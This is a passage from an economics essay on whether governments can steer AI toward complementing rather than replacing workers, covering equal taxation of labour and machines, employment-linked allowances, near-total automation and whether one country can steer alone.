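Acemoglu and colleagues unintentionally provide evidence for Smith's argument. They praise an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work and checks the results, and they criticise the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two are technically much the same and that the employer's intention makes the difference. They can't say which design will prevail or whether employers will end up using the cleaners' assistant for surveillance, and an official approving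 research grants would have even less information to judge by.

### Do prices remove the need to predict?

Supporters of steering can answer that a government doesn't have to judge inventions if it changes prices. With a carbon tax, for example, officials set a price on emissions, and engineers work out whether better batteries or lighter cars are the cheaper way to avoid the tax.

Taxing workers and machines at the same rate passes this test. In the earlier example, a 20 percent tax on both would make the worker cost $52,500 and the machine $62,500, so the employer would keep the worker. If the machine's owner needed only $35,000 after tax, the machine would cost $43,750 and the employer would still buy it. Equal tax rates therefore let useful automation go ahead without requiring officials to know what the machine does.

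Governments would find it hard to narrow the tax gap between labour and equipment. Cutting labour taxes loses revenue, and standard theory advises against taxing the normal return on equipment. The shift to consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood propose wouldn't solve the problem either. Firms get back the value-added tax they pay on a machine but get no refund for wages, so for most workers the tax advantage of machines would stay roughly the same.

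The comparison with carbon fails once a government wants to go beyond equal treatment and favour AI that complements workers, because it cannot measure that effect the way it measures emissions. A special tax on AI would fall on software that helps radiologists read images as well as on software that replaces clerks. A subsidy for "pro-worker AI" would need someone to decide which products qualify, and software companies would have a reason to claim that theirs do.

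Officials could instead reward a result, such as employment. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) lists employment-linked investment allowances, which would tie a firm's tax break on equipment to its employment. A tax office can count employees without predicting anything. But the allowances would also reward many firms for hiring they had already planned, or for taking business and jobs from rivals.

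Even a correct price might change what firms buy more than what researchers invent. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) studied links between American manufacturing industries and found that new knowledge, rather than market demand, drove innovation. That would favour research funding over taxes. However, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016) that carmakers patented more clean technology when fuel prices were higher, which would favour taxes. The car study is more relevant here because it looks at prices directly, though fuel economy is a much clearer target than complementing workers.

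Smith's objections are therefore decisive against a panel that picks inventions, but not against equal taxation. They are also weaker against procurement than they seem, because a public hospital has to choose some software anyway, and it can try a product on a few wards and ask the nurses before buying more.

### If AI can do nearly all work

Acemoglu and colleagues think AI that can do everything is distant, and that it would be foolish to plan as if it were certain. For now, they expect AI to work better as a collaborator, because it has to be nearly flawless to replace an expert but can make mistakes when assisting one. This argument is good for surgery but applies less to work that a customer can check before paying, such as a design or a translation, and AI agents already complete about two in five freelance projects to a professional standard.

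Steering loses much of its value if AI becomes that capable. In a later version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first but decline past a critical threshold. Policy should then shift towards redistribution.

The automation model helps explain why. Suppose there are 99 units of capital and one of labour. Firms automate 99 percent of tasks, output is 100 and workers receive 1. To raise workers' income by 8.6, about as much as the first step in the earlier case, the government would have to limit automation to 88.5 percent of tasks. Output would fall by 17 percent, compared with 2 percent in the earlier case. Few tax systems waste that much, so it would be cheaper to let firms automate and give people money directly.

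Korinek and Stiglitz would then steer AI towards improving human well-being instead of labour productivity. Developers might, for instance, automate the dullest parts of a job and leave the parts people enjoy, even if doing the opposite would save more money.

Until then, the value of steering depends on timing. Employers can respond to a tax change within a year or two, but a research programme may take a decade to produce tools that people use. Most of that research would arrive too late if Korinek is right that societies may have only a few years, but it could shape much of the transition if DeLong's estimate of 30 years is closer.

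### Can one country steer alone?

A country can influence how its employers use AI more easily than it can influence what the world's laboratories invent. Hospitals and schools mostly serve local people, so a government can favour tools that support nurses and teachers without losing business to foreign competitors. But if it makes automation expensive for call centres or software firms, customers can buy from a country that doesn't, and the jobs disappear anyway.

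America's health-care market is large enough that developers will build products to suit it, while small countries generally have to choose among products designed for other markets. China's cabinet has also told officials to favour innovation that creates jobs, so the two countries that lead in AI could in principle push its development in the same direction without a treaty. But neither has yet shown that it would accept slower automation while the other automated faster.

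Poor countries have the most at stake in how AI develops but the least influence over it. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that labour-saving AI could reverse developing countries' gains from joining the world economy, since their advantage has often been cheap labour. These countries can't tax or regulate the foreign laboratories that make this technology, but they can benefit from tools that others develop. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson are helping to build an AI tool that shows teachers which pupils are struggling and with what, and they plan to test it first in a large Indian state and then in Kenya and Nigeria. If it works, American schools could use it too. Each government has a reason to underfund such tools because much of the benefit goes to other countries.
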